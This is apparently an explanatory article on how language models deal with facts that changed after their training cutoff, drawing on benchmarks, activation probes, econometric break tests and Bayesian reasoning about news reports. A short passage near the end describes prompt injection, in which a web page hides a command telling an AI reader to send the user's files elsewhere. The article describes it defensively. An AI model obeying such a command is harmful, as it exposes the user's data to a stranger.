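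Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, criticized that test for covering less than two years with only 2,769 questions. For their own test, they used language models to write 31,510 questions from daily news published between January 2020 and December 2024. The tested models' average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on questions with four options.

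Accuracy was already falling before the cutoff. On the four-option questions, GPT-4's score fell by an average of 4% a year before its April 2023 cutoff and 19% a year afterwards, but on the true-or-false questions it fell faster before the cutoff than after. Most models also began to decline more steeply around September 2021, whatever their own cutoff. Dai and colleagues suggest that training collections contain too much text from before that date. The questions may also have become harder, since most models' scores declined somewhat even when the models were given the relevant article.

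News questions partly measure forecasting, because a well-informed guess about an election can be right. Precise figures are harder to guess. When Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict financial figures as if it were the month before, it was right 83% of the time for periods within its knowledge and 39% for later ones, where chance is about 27%. *FutureBench* (2026), which has 1,802 questions on events from November 2024 to April 2026, likewise reports low accuracy when models answer from memory about events after their cutoff.

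These averages can hide how badly a model does on the facts that have changed. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models on 115 questions about German laws amended after November 2024. One was whether a tenant could object to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The answer was yes, because a requirement for a signed letter had ended that January. Without search, GPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion 40% of the time, but many questions had only two possible conclusions, and its legal reasoning was never fully correct. The prompt included a sentence to use when a model lacked the information to answer. GPT-5.1 never used it, even though the cases took place after its cutoff, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 used it 22 times.

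## Can a model's internal signals reveal that a fact is out of date?

Estimates based on how long facts usually last give every football coach the same chance of having left. A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, might contain more specific information. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to use activations to identify facts that had changed since the model's cutoff. It did far better than methods based on the model's confidence. But the model can't have read about those changes, so the classifier must have relied on something other than knowledge of them, and the experiments don't establish what.

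### Stale recall and invention

Elbadry and colleagues wrote 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organization or owned a company in a given year between 2010 and 2026. They took the correct answers from the public database Wikidata as it stood in April 2026. They asked six small models these questions and compared each answer with the full list of people or firms that had held the position. The table shows the five main groups of answers, with examples from Llama 2, whose cutoff was September 2022.

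| Group | Changed since the cutoff? | Question | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and correct | No | Head of the Bank of England, 2014 | Carney | Carney |
| Anachronism | No | Owner of Dynabook, 2020 | Toshiba | Sharp |
| Stale recall | Yes | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain, 2026 | Tuchel | Luis Enrique |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | Governor of Pennsylvania, 2024 | Wolf | Shapiro |
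| Invention | Yes | Coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026 | Bilić | Jelavić |

Thomas Tuchel had already left Paris Saint-Germain by Llama 2's cutoff, while Tom Wolf was still governor of Pennsylvania. Both answers are stale recall in the usual sense, because both were once correct. The researchers use the term only for answers that were already out of date at the cutoff, like Tuchel, and their separate tests of stale recall cover only those. An invented answer can name a real person, such as the coach Slaven Bilić, as long as the records don't list that person in the position.

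The distinction matters because adding a date can make an outdated answer correct, as in "Wolf was governor in 2022," but can't correct an invented name. When a fact had changed, the six models together gave 2,139 invented answers and 850 outdated ones.

### Why confidence misses outdated answers

A common way to look for errors is to measure how undecided the model is. If it gives the possible next words probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

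H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is zero when one word has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, applied the same idea to meanings. They had a model answer each question ten times, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and computed the entropy of the groups. Ten answers split 4, 3 and 3 among three names have an entropy of 1.09, while ten answers with the same name have an entropy of 0.

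They scored the method by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. However, Farquhar and colleagues warn that semantic entropy isn't suited to consistent errors learned from the training data. Stale recall is such an error, because a model that has read Wolf's name thousands of times may well give it ten times out of ten.

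Elbadry and colleagues found that entropy averaged 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for stale answers and 2.93 for fabricated ones. A filter that rejected answers above the 80th percentile of entropy still let through 55% of the stale answers, with a range of 37% to 72% across models. Models were more confident in about 31% of stale answers than in the median correct answer. That share would be 50% if they were equally confident in both kinds, so confidence helps distinguish stale answers from correct ones, but too little to rely on.

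Detectors that read activations can have the same problem. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) divided errors by whether they came from a learned association. "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" is an error that does, because much of what people write about Obama mentions Chicago. To identify these errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's answer probabilities changed. They found that recalling a wrong association produced activations much like those produced by recalling a right one. Existing detectors scored 0.86 to 0.93 on errors that depended little on the name, but only about 0.48 to 0.69 on errors that depended heavily on it.

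Training the model to decline didn't solve this problem. It learned to decline 82% of the questions where its error had depended little on the name, but only 33% of those where the error came from a learned association. Cheang and colleagues didn't study outdated facts, but "Wolf is governor" should look even more like a correct memory, because it used to be true.

### A probe for changed facts

Elbadry and colleagues trained a linear probe directly on whether a fact had changed. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

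score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the model at the first word of its answer, and σ is the function that converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The probe learns w and b from labeled examples, while the language model stays the same. The researchers kept a fifth of the facts out of training to test the probe.

A probe could score well just by using the year in the question, since a question about 2016 can't involve a change after 2022. The researchers therefore trained and tested the probes only on questions about years after each model's cutoff, which lowered the scores by 0.07 on average. The table gives the AUROC for telling changed facts from unchanged ones, averaged over the six models.

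| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Probabilities of the next word | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | Agreement among ten answers | 0.54 |
| SAPLMA | Activations, trained to predict truth | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Activations, trained to predict semantic entropy | 0.57 |
| Linear probe for changed facts | Activations, trained on known changes | 0.89 |

The probe scored between 0.83 and 0.95, depending on the model, while eleven other methods each averaged between 0.49 and 0.57. A probe that scores 0.89 still makes many mistakes. If its outputs for changed and unchanged facts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of unchanged facts will catch about two-thirds of the changed ones. If a fifth of all facts have changed, 37% of the flags will be false alarms.

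The comparison probably makes the other methods look worse than they are. They detect wrong or uncertain answers, and these small models were usually wrong about unchanged facts too. Llama 2 got 1,741 of 2,020 questions about unchanged facts wrong. If the test questions had the same mix of right and wrong answers, a detector that perfectly separated the two would score only about 0.57, because it would flag most of the unchanged facts. The entropy screen is better evidence that a model's confidence doesn't reveal when the fact it recalls is out of date.

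Most of the answers about changed facts were inventions, so we can also learn little about stale recall from the headline score alone. But in every model, the probe's average score was positive for stale recall and negative for anachronisms. The model names a former holder in both cases, so the probe wasn't just reacting to old names. A second probe, trained to distinguish stale recall from invention, scored 0.89 to 0.99. Activations therefore show fairly clearly whether a model is recalling something, which fits what Cheang and colleagues found.

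Elbadry and colleagues argue that the signal is independent of both correctness and uncertainty, and that methods based on either therefore can't detect it. The probe's weights were nearly at right angles to those of the correctness and uncertainty probes, with cosines of at most 0.14, where 0 is a right angle. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 activations typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. More convincingly, removing the directions for correctness and uncertainty from the activations changed the new probe's AUROC by no more than 0.001. Still, in one analysis of the model Mistral, the correctness score alone separated changed from unchanged facts with an AUROC of 0.71, so methods based on correctness can detect change to some extent.

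### What the probe could be detecting

Unless some of the training text is newer than the stated cutoff, a probe on a model's activations can in effect only forecast a later change, using signs that were already visible and that tend to precede one. If two worlds are identical until the cutoff, and a month later a club fires its coach in one and keeps her in the other, the same training would produce the same model in both. The same question would then produce the same activations and the same probe score, whether or not the coach was fired.

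In September 2022, for example, Pennsylvania Governor Tom Wolf could not run again in that November's election, and Josh Shapiro was already his party's nominee. The training data could therefore have included both a sign that the state would soon have a new governor and the name of Wolf's likely successor.

An experiment by Elbadry and colleagues somewhat supports the idea that the activations reflect rival names. They computed the average difference in activations between stale and correct answers about heads of government, then added this direction to the activations, scaled to the activations' average size. This lowered the outdated name's raw score in all five models tested. The current holder's score rose by 4.04 in Gemma 2 9B but by only 0.03 in Llama 2. Because correct and invented answers often shifted in a similar way, the researchers conclude that the direction reflects competition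 between possible holders rather than staleness itself. They don't report adding a random direction of the same size for comparison.

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) shows why such a control matters. In a similar experiment, its chosen direction switched 29% to 62% of outdated answers to the newer name, but a random direction switched 18% to 31%. The paper studied conflicts in which a model had learned both names but preferred the old one unless the question gave a date. It started with 8,746 changes of position between 2010 and 2024 and excluded those where the model showed too little knowledge of the new name. Conflicts made up 4% to 10% of the remaining changes, and putting a date before the question recovered the new name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts.

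If competition between names explained the earlier result, a probe should detect these conflicts too. But the linear probe that Hossain and colleagues trained for this scored only 0.47 to 0.66. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Hossain's used models without post-training, read the activations before the answer began, and gave the probe few conflicts to learn from. Its plain questions also contained no year, which makes it more likely that the year served as a cue in the other study. Even among years after the cutoff, a question about 2026 is more likely to involve a change than one about 2024.

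A probe might also rely on the type of position. Fierro and colleagues trained linear probes to tell changeable facts from permanent ones and tested them on types of fact not seen in training. Accuracy was 74% to 89%, compared with 60% to 64% for a classifier that saw only the wording of the sentence templates. Dey and colleagues later reproduced other results from that study but did not repeat the probe. All four types of position in the newer study can change, but at different rates. If 40% of coaches and 10% of owners had changed since the cutoff, and the questions were split evenly between the two, a probe that recognized only the type of position would score 0.70.

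Activations may also reflect how thoroughly or how recently a model learned something. *Lüshi-1840* is a language model for classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports the model's surprisal, year by year, on histories compiled after that date. Surprisal rose gradually and began rising before 1840, because the court chronicles that dominate the later training data end in 1820. The rise therefore shows that the training data covered a period thinly, rather than that the model knew anything had changed.

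Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (*Fresh in memory*, 2025) fine-tuned a small model on six sets of facts about people, one set after another. A linear probe could distinguish the first set from the last with about 90% accuracy, even for people not included in the probe's training data. A similar signal could help a model distinguish old knowledge from new, but pre-training usually mixes text from different years, so a model may not learn facts in chronological order.

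### The same question put to two models

To rule out cues in the questions, Elbadry and colleagues gave pairs of models the same questions about facts that had changed between the two models' cutoffs. One pair was Llama 2, with a cutoff of September 2022, and Llama 3.1, with a cutoff of December 2023. Across twelve pairs, the model with the earlier cutoff had the higher probe score 97.5% to 99.8% of the time. Because the questions were identical, the researchers conclude that the difference must come from what each model knows.

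Two probes could give different scores even if they used only the question, because each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff. If a team appointed its coach in early 2023, for example, that is labeled a change for Llama 2 but not for Llama 3.1. Some of the facts also seem to have been in the probes' training data, so the probes may have memorized some of the answers. One comparison used 985 questions, but the held-out fifth of the full set contains only about 700.

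A classifier trained on the same labels but given only the question would show how much these cues explain. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, propose a subtraction of this kind:

contribution of the model's own knowledge ≈ full score − score from the question alone

One study found that existing methods for predicting a model's errors relied heavily on cues such as the subject area and the form of the question, and that methods relying on these cues did worse on new kinds of questions. Elbadry and colleagues report neither a score for a predictor that sees only the question nor separate scores for coaches, owners and the other positions. Without those scores, we can't tell from their pairs of models whether a probe detects anything specific to one model's knowledge.

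### A signal the models barely use

The models seem to make little use of any staleness signal in their activations when they answer. Elbadry and colleagues removed the direction that separated stale from correct answers about heads of government. None of 300 answers changed in Llama 2, and 4% to 9% changed in three other models. But this was not the direction the probe had learned, and a model may represent the same information in more than one place, so the test doesn't show that the models ignore the signal.

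The signal may also be readable from a model's output scores, without a probe. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered yes to every question in a test of validity and so was right exactly half the time. Yet the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the cases with an AUROC of 0.887. Researchers could try this method on outdated facts by asking a model whether an answer is likely to have changed and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The general confidence measures in the comparison don't test this.

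All six models were small (two to nine billion weights) and had cutoffs no later than June 2024, so the results may not hold for the much larger models of 2026. The four kinds of position also have clear holders and exact dates, unlike a medical guideline that a profession adopts gradually. No independent replication seems to have been published.

The probe would also be hard to train for a new model, because training requires a list of facts that changed after the cutoff, and few such changes have happened when the cutoff is only a few months old. As the list grows, the developer could give the model the new facts instead. The probe would be useful only for changes missing from the list, and only to people with access to the model's activations, which companies usually don't provide for their commercial models.

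## When should new evidence overrule what the model remembers?

A language model can learn of a change that happened after its cutoff only from text in its input, such as a search result or a user's remark, and that text may be wrong. Economists face a similar problem when new figures contradict their models. They have several tests of whether the data justify giving up an old relationship between variables, but most of these tests need a series of new observations, while a language model often has only a single headline.

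### Tests for a break

The Chow test, published in 1960, is for a suspected break on a known date, such as the day a law took effect. The economist fits the model once to the whole sample, then separately to the data before and after the date. If nothing changed, two separate fits should be hardly better than one. The test statistic is

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

where S is the sum of squared errors from the single fit, S₁ and S₂ are the sums from the separate fits, k is the number of coefficients and n is the number of observations. With 54 observations, two coefficients, S = 140 and S₁ + S₂ = 100, F is 10, far above the 5% threshold of about 3.2. The second fit needs more observations than it has coefficients, so here at least three must follow the break, and a reliable result usually takes many more.

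If the date of the break is unknown, the economist can compute the statistic for every possible date and take the largest value. Checking many dates makes a high value more likely to turn up by chance, so the threshold has to be higher. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, note that most such tests in economics exclude dates near either end of the sample. A test that leaves out 15% of 100 quarterly figures at each end can't date a break to any of the last 15 quarters, which is almost four years.

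The Bai–Perron method finds several breaks at once by choosing the dates that give the smallest total squared error. With 200 observations, there are about 1.3 million ways to place three breaks, but these all use the same 20,100 possible segments, so a computer can fit each segment once and combine the results. Each segment must have a minimum length, so this method also can't detect very recent breaks.

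CUSUM (cumulative sum) adds up a model's forecast errors. In a stable world the positive and negative errors mostly cancel, but after a location shift the total drifts in one direction. In the earlier worked example, the old model's forecasts were 1.5 too low in every period and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. After n periods the total averages 1.5n, while noise alone would give it a standard deviation of √n. The average total therefore crosses a simple threshold of two standard deviations after two periods.

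That calculation starts the sum at the break, which requires knowing when the break happened. If the economist has already added up 100 ordinary errors, the standard deviation n periods after the break is √(100 + n), and the average total takes 15 periods to cross the threshold. A related test, MOSUM, avoids this by adding up only the most recent errors. Casini and Perron also warn that CUSUM-type tests can become less likely to detect a break as it gets larger, because the errors after the break can inflate the estimate of ordinary noise.

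Real-time monitoring means testing again whenever a new figure arrives. Twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years. Real tests reuse much of the same data, which lowers the yearly rate but keeps it above 5%. Monitoring methods therefore set a stricter threshold, which makes them slower to detect a real break.

Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, test a model's forecasts instead of its coefficients. For each new forecast they compute

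surprise loss = loss on the new forecast − average loss in the data used to fit the model

where the loss can be the squared error. They then average the surprise losses and divide by the standard error. A reliable model's average should be close to zero. In the worked example, the squared error averaged 1 before the break and 3.25 after it, so the surprise loss averages 2.25. When Giacomini and Rossi applied the test to forecasts of US inflation from the Phillips curve, they found some evidence of a breakdown, which they linked to the volatility of inflation and changes in the Federal Reserve's policy.

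Their theory assumes many observations both before and after the split. A brief failure can also disappear in the average. If the surprise loss is 2.25 for four quarters and zero for the other 36, it averages only 0.225. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (Casini, 2018) therefore compares neighboring blocks of forecasts and looks for the largest jump between them. Even a clear jump doesn't prove that the old relationship is gone, since any model makes larger errors in a more volatile period.

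Casini and Perron report a result by the econometrician Jushan Bai that if a great many data series shift at the same time, the date of the shift can be estimated precisely even with only one later observation per series. By analogy, a language model might learn more from twenty small discrepancies in its input, such as unfamiliar product names and higher version numbers, than from one dramatic headline. The passage of time alone would explain all of them. Nobody seems to have tested this on language models, and Bai's result holds only if the series do shift together.

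### A break or a bad figure?

A single surprising figure may reflect a real change in the series or a measurement error, and an economist who guesses wrong can make her forecast worse. Suppose the series has averaged 2, the latest published figure is 5, and the old model forecasts 3.5 for the next period. If the average has really moved to 5, she should raise the forecast to 5. If a clerk mistyped the figure and the true value was 2, she should lower the forecast to 2. Leaving the forecast alone gives an error of 1.5 either way, while correcting it in the wrong direction gives an error of 3.

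If p is the probability that the shift is real, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is

5p + 2(1 − p)

so 3.5 is the best forecast only if the two explanations are equally likely. After a few periods, the economist can usually tell which is right. A typing error disappears when the statistical office revises the figure, while a real shift shows up again in the next one. More frequent data, such as monthly instead of quarterly figures, can also help, as Castle and colleagues note.

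A language model faces the same problem when it sees a surprising headline. The news may be real, or the headline may be a mistake, a joke or a forgery. The model can't wait a few months for revisions, but it can consider how likely the reported change was before the headline appeared, and it can often search for a second source.

### How much one headline should count

Bayes' rule gives the calculation in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

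odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if true / chance of the report if false)

Suppose a model finds a report that a new person holds an office. If the model had a 90% chance of finding such a report if the change happened and a 2% chance if it didn't, the report is 45 times more likely if the change happened.

If an office changes hands every four years on average, there is a 20% chance that someone new holds it eleven months after the cutoff. Those are odds of 0.25. A report of a new officeholder that multiplies the odds by 45 raises them to 11.25, or a probability of 92%. A model that treats the cutoff as the present might start at 0.1% instead. The same report would raise that to only about 4%, so the model would go on naming the old officeholder.

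The model can avoid this mistake without knowing the precise date. One report of this quality makes the change more likely than not if the starting probability is above 1 in 46, or 2.2%. For this office, the probability reaches that level only about a month after the cutoff. Gemini 3 dismissed Karpathy's news articles as fakes, as one would expect if its starting probability were close to zero, although nobody has shown that this was the cause.

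Each further independent report multiplies the odds by 45. An exact copy of the first report doesn't change the odds, because once the first report exists, the copy is equally likely whether the story is true or false.

| Evidence | Starting at 20% | Starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 92% | 4% |
| Two independent reports | 99.8% | 67% |
| Three independent reports | over 99.9% | 99% |
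| One report and any number of exact copies | 92% | 4% |

Many real reports are only partly independent of each other. Suppose a second outlet does its own reporting 20% of the time and otherwise reprints the first outlet's story without checking it. Its article is only 1.2 times as likely to appear if the story is true as if it is false, so it raises the probability that the story is true from 4.3% to 5.2%. Ten websites that carry the same news agency story may provide little more evidence than one.

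Models don't discount copies in this way. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or organization, and attributed each table to an invented source. Most of the models favored government sources, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. But when the researchers showed the social media user's table twice, every model switched to favoring it over the government's. The repetition moved the preference by about 30 percentage points on average, although it added no new source.

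Showing the models identical tables from two different users shifted their preference by 34 points. Naming both users above a single table shifted it by only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government source. The models evidently reacted to the repeated text rather than the number of people behind it. Telling them that repetition alone shouldn't influence their choice reduced the effect but often did not remove it. Combining fine-tuning with an instruction to consider the sources reduced the effect by up to 79% in one small model.

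The models had to answer without first reasoning in writing, so a current model that can compare its sources before answering might do better. But in ordinary use, the copies would be harder to spot than two identical tables.

### What models do when text contradicts memory

A model could make either of two mistakes, accepting false text or rejecting true text. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured both in *ClashEval*, which tested six models that are now old. They asked the models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and names, first without a document and then with one. They had changed the correct answer in some documents, either multiplying a number by a factor from 0.1 to 10 or replacing a name with a similar or absurd one.

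| Model | Followed the document when only memory was right | Followed the document when only it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |

These models were much more likely to accept a false document than to stick with a wrong memory, which they did in only 4% to 7% of cases. The documents in *ClashEval* contained plain facts on obscure subjects, and nothing in them implied that the model was wrong about the date, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with chatbots' refusals to believe the news.

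Wu and colleagues found that models followed a document less often when its answer was further from the one they remembered, and when they were more confident in their memory. For example, GPT-4o wrongly recalled the maximum daily dose of a psychiatric drug as 20 mg. It accepted the correct figure of 30 mg when a document gave it, and a false figure of 45 mg, but not 300 mg.

Resisting evidence that differs greatly from memory and trusting memory more when the model is confident both make sense for facts that don't change. For outdated facts, these habits can do harm, because a real change may be large and a model can be confident in an answer that used to be right. A model that rejects large surprises has the same weakness as CUSUM-type tests, which can miss the biggest breaks. In the conflicts that Hossain and colleagues studied, the model has already learned the newer name, so a supplied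 document may only have to make the model favor it over the older one.

### True text from the wrong date

An accurate document can still give the wrong answer to a question about another time. In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models who held a position on some past date, then gave them a paragraph about the current holder. For example, they asked who was president of the United States in July 2007 and supplied a paragraph about Donald Trump's election in November 2024. They also tried the same paragraphs with the dates removed.

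| Model | Correct without a paragraph | Correct with a paragraph | Gave the paragraph's answer | Gave it when dates were removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 57% | 15% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 61% | 3% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 27% | 64% | 88% |
| Phi-4 | 48% | 10% | 78% | 86% |

All four models relied on the paragraph more when it had no dates, so they were using the dates to some extent. The dates prevented most of these errors for GPT-4o and Llama, but Qwen and Phi-4 often took the current holder's name even when the paragraph included dates. Software that removes publication dates from web pages before passing the pages to a model would make this mistake more likely.

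Zhu and colleagues also tested the reverse by pairing a question about the end of 2024 with a paragraph about a former holder. This is closer to what happens when a search returns an old page. GPT-4o got 62% of these questions right, and Qwen2.5 72B got 39% right. Some of the models had cutoffs before the end of 2024, so both their memory and the paragraph could be out of date.

A legal case normally depends on the law in force when the events happened, so a model should not always follow the newest text or always follow its memory. Prior and colleagues asked about recent amendments to German statutes and also about cases governed by an older version, such as whether a police officer could order a blood test without a judge in March 2017, five months before the rule changed.

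The researchers compared answers from memory, answers with web search, and answers with date-filtered retrieval. The retrieval system took the date of the events from the question, discarded every version of the law not in force then, and gave the model the relevant paragraphs from what remained. The table shows how often the legal conclusion was right. The last column has two figures where the researchers' two ways of choosing paragraphs gave different results.

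| Model | Law that applied | Memory | Web search | Date-filtered retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Newer | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Newer | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| GPT-5.2 | Older | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Older | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

Web search scored 20 to 24 points higher on cases from after October 2014 than on earlier ones, probably because search engines tend to return current law. When Prior and colleagues removed the date filter on some of the questions, accuracy dropped substantially, which means that much of the improvement came from filtering by date and not just from having the statutes.

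The conditions were favorable because the questions stated the date of the events and the database contained every version of the law. Even so, GPT-5.1's legal reasoning on the newer law was fully correct less than half the time with the filter, compared with 3% of the time using web search. Having the right text didn't guarantee that the model would apply it correctly.

### An unstable balance

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models and found no fixed tendency to trust text or memory that a developer could measure and adjust. They gave the models false statements, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. Larger models stayed with memory more often, but the answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. In one model, Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with a sentence beginning "Of course" changed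 how often it gave the remembered answer by 95 percentage points.

Post-training had no consistent effect either. It made the Qwen3 models 13 points less likely to give the remembered answer, but it made the standard assistant versions of Ministral 3 more likely to give it, by 21 points. Expanding the false statement into a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to accept it. Fluent writing is weak evidence that a statement is true, because a forger can also write well, and can do so with almost no effort by using a language model.

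The false statements were about capitals and other mostly stable facts, so the model's memory was usually right. A model that rejected them might reject real news just as readily. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) similarly argues that existing remedies favor either the supplied text or the model's memory instead of adapting to the case.

### Reasons for suspicion

Models shouldn't believe everything they read. A question may contain a false premise, as when someone asks who was president of the United States in 1712. Zhu and colleagues included such impossible dates in their test, along with dates in 2050, and counted only "Unknown" as correct. GPT-4o recognized 98% of the impossible past dates and 99% of the future ones. Llama 3 70B recognized only 75% and 29%, so it often named someone for 2050. Dates just after the cutoff are harder than 2050 because they may be the present, and a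 model that treats them as impossible will reject true news.

Some false pages mislead a model without anyone intending it. Wu and colleagues mention that Google's AI summaries advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had found mistaken or satirical pages. People also try to deceive models on purpose, and a report is weaker evidence when someone has a reason to fake it. Suppose a user has such a reason, so the chance of seeing the report when the story is false rises from 2% to 30%. The report is then only three times as likely if the story is true as if it is false. It raises a probability of 20% to 43%, compared with 92% if the chance had stayed at 2%.

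Another danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides a command in a web page, such as one telling any AI that reads the page to send the user's files to a certain address. The page may also contain accurate news. The model should use the news as evidence and ignore the command, because being right about the world doesn't give the page's author authority over the model. Fouilhé and colleagues note that models need to resist false information from such attacks as well as accept true updates, so a general rule of trusting the input would be unsafe.

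### Telling news from forgery

The date of the claimed event is a useful first check. If the event falls after the effective cutoff, the model's failure to remember it is not evidence against it, which ChatGPT overlooked in the case of Maduro's capture. If the event falls well before the cutoff, having no memory of it is evidence that it didn't happen. Suppose the model would remember 95% of real events of that kind and would never remember one that didn't happen. Having no memory of the event then divides the odds that it happened by 20, which lowers the 92% probability from the earlier example to 36%. The check is weaker for the last months before the cutoff because the training data covers them thinly.

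Second, the model should check where the text came from. A page that a search tool fetches from the publisher's own site is harder for a user to alter than a pasted article. The fetched page may still be wrong, so the model should look for another source that did its own reporting. Two articles that share whole sentences, or the same unusual mistake, probably have a common origin and should count as one source. Repetition strongly influenced models in Schuster and colleagues' tests, so models are unlikely to recognize shared origins reliably without help. Software could group near-identical articles before the model sees them, though it would have to record who published each one.

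A real change leaves traces in documents about other things. A new president signs laws, meets foreign leaders and appears in passing in articles about trade or sport. Hundreds of unrelated pages on different sites are much harder to forge than a single announcement. If a major change supposedly happened months ago and a working search finds no such traces, the claim is probably false. Missing traces are only weak evidence against an event from the past hour, because most of those pages wouldn't exist yet.

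The strangeness of news is a much poorer guide, because a year or two after a model's training cutoff, many true headlines will look odd compared with its training data.

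## How do economic forecasters correct for a break?

Once new figures point to a break, a forecaster would ideally work out what changed and rebuild her model, but collecting enough data to do so may take years. In the meantime she can use a robust forecasting device, a method that adapts quickly when an average moves, whatever the cause. Castle and colleagues compare these devices to insurance. The devices limit forecast errors after a break, but usually make forecasts less accurate when nothing has changed.

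### Adding the last error

Intercept correction adds the model's latest forecast error to its next forecast. In the worked example, the series used to average 2 and now averages 5, but the old model still forecasts 1 + 0.5 × the latest value. Suppose the last two values were 5 and 5.4. The old model forecast 3.5 for the second value, so its latest error was 1.9. It forecasts 3.7 for the next period, and adding 1.9 gives 5.6. Someone who knew the new equation would forecast 2.5 + 0.5 × 5.4 = 5.2. The correction removed the bias of 1.5 but added 0.4 of noise from the previous period.

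If b is the old model's bias, each of its errors is b plus that period's noise. The error of the corrected forecast is

(b + new noise) − (b + last period's noise) = new noise − last period's noise

The correction removes the bias b but doubles the noise variance from σ² to 2σ². Without the correction, the mean squared error is b² + σ², so the correction lowers the error only if b² is larger than σ². In the example, σ² is 1 and b² is 2.25, and the correction lowers the mean squared error from 3.25 to 2. If the average had moved only from 2 to 3, the bias would be 0.5, and the correction would raise the error from 1.25 to 2.

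A forecaster who isn't sure whether a break has happened could leave the correction on permanently. If the old model has a bias of 1.5 for a fraction f of the time, its mean squared error averages 1 + 2.25f, compared with about 2 for the corrected forecasts. The permanent correction therefore lowers the average error only if the model is out of date more than 44% of the time.

She can add the average of the last four errors instead, which brings in only a quarter as much noise. The mean squared error is then 1.25 once all four errors come from after the shift, but the correction takes longer to reach full size. One period after the shift, only one of the four errors reflects it, so the forecast is still 1.125 too low on average and the mean squared error is 2.52. A period later it falls to 1.81, which is already lower than the 2 from adding the last error alone.

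Both versions assume that the recent errors will persist. Suppose a one-off event lifts the series from 2 to 5 but causes no lasting change. The old model correctly forecasts 3.5 for the next period. Its last error was 3, so the corrected forecast is 6.5, which is 3 too high.

To forecast further ahead, the forecaster also has to decide how long to keep adding the error. Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, compared several choices using British wages and prices. They fitted a model to data up to the end of 1979, then forecast through the 1980s and early 1990s, when the old long-run relation between wages, prices and unemployment seemed to have changed. The table shows how much too high the earnings forecasts were on average, followed by the standard deviation of the errors, both in percent.

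| Forecast horizon | Uncorrected | Last error added | Average of last four added | Model in changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.9 / 1.4 | 0.1 / 1.2 | 0.2 / 1.1 | 0.4 / 1.2 |
| 1 year | 3.6 / 3.8 | 0.9 / 4.4 | 1.3 / 2.9 | 1.9 / 2.6 |
| 3 years | 8.9 / 3.7 | 3.2 / 12.2 | 4.1 / 8.0 | 7.0 / 2.8 |

In the two corrected columns, they added the error at every step of the forecast. This removed much of the bias, even three years ahead, but it also accumulated noise. The typical three-year error, which combines bias and scatter, rose from 9.6% to 12.6% when they added the last error and fell to 9.0% when they added the average of four errors. When they corrected only the first quarter of each forecast, the scatter hardly grew, but most of the bias returned at longer horizons.

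For forecasts one quarter ahead, the corrections reduced the scatter as well as the bias, which the simple theory doesn't predict. The model's errors probably drifted over the decade, so each one contained some information about the next.

### Starting from the latest value

Differencing removes the old average from the forecast altogether. The old model predicts that the series will close half of its gap from 2. Subtracting the same equation for the period before leaves

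forecast change = 0.5 × latest change

and the 2 has dropped out. After values of 5 and 5.4, the forecast is 5.4 + 0.2 = 5.6, exactly what intercept correction gave. Castle and colleagues show that the two methods are identical for forecasts one period ahead, if the forecaster differences the fitted model in this way.

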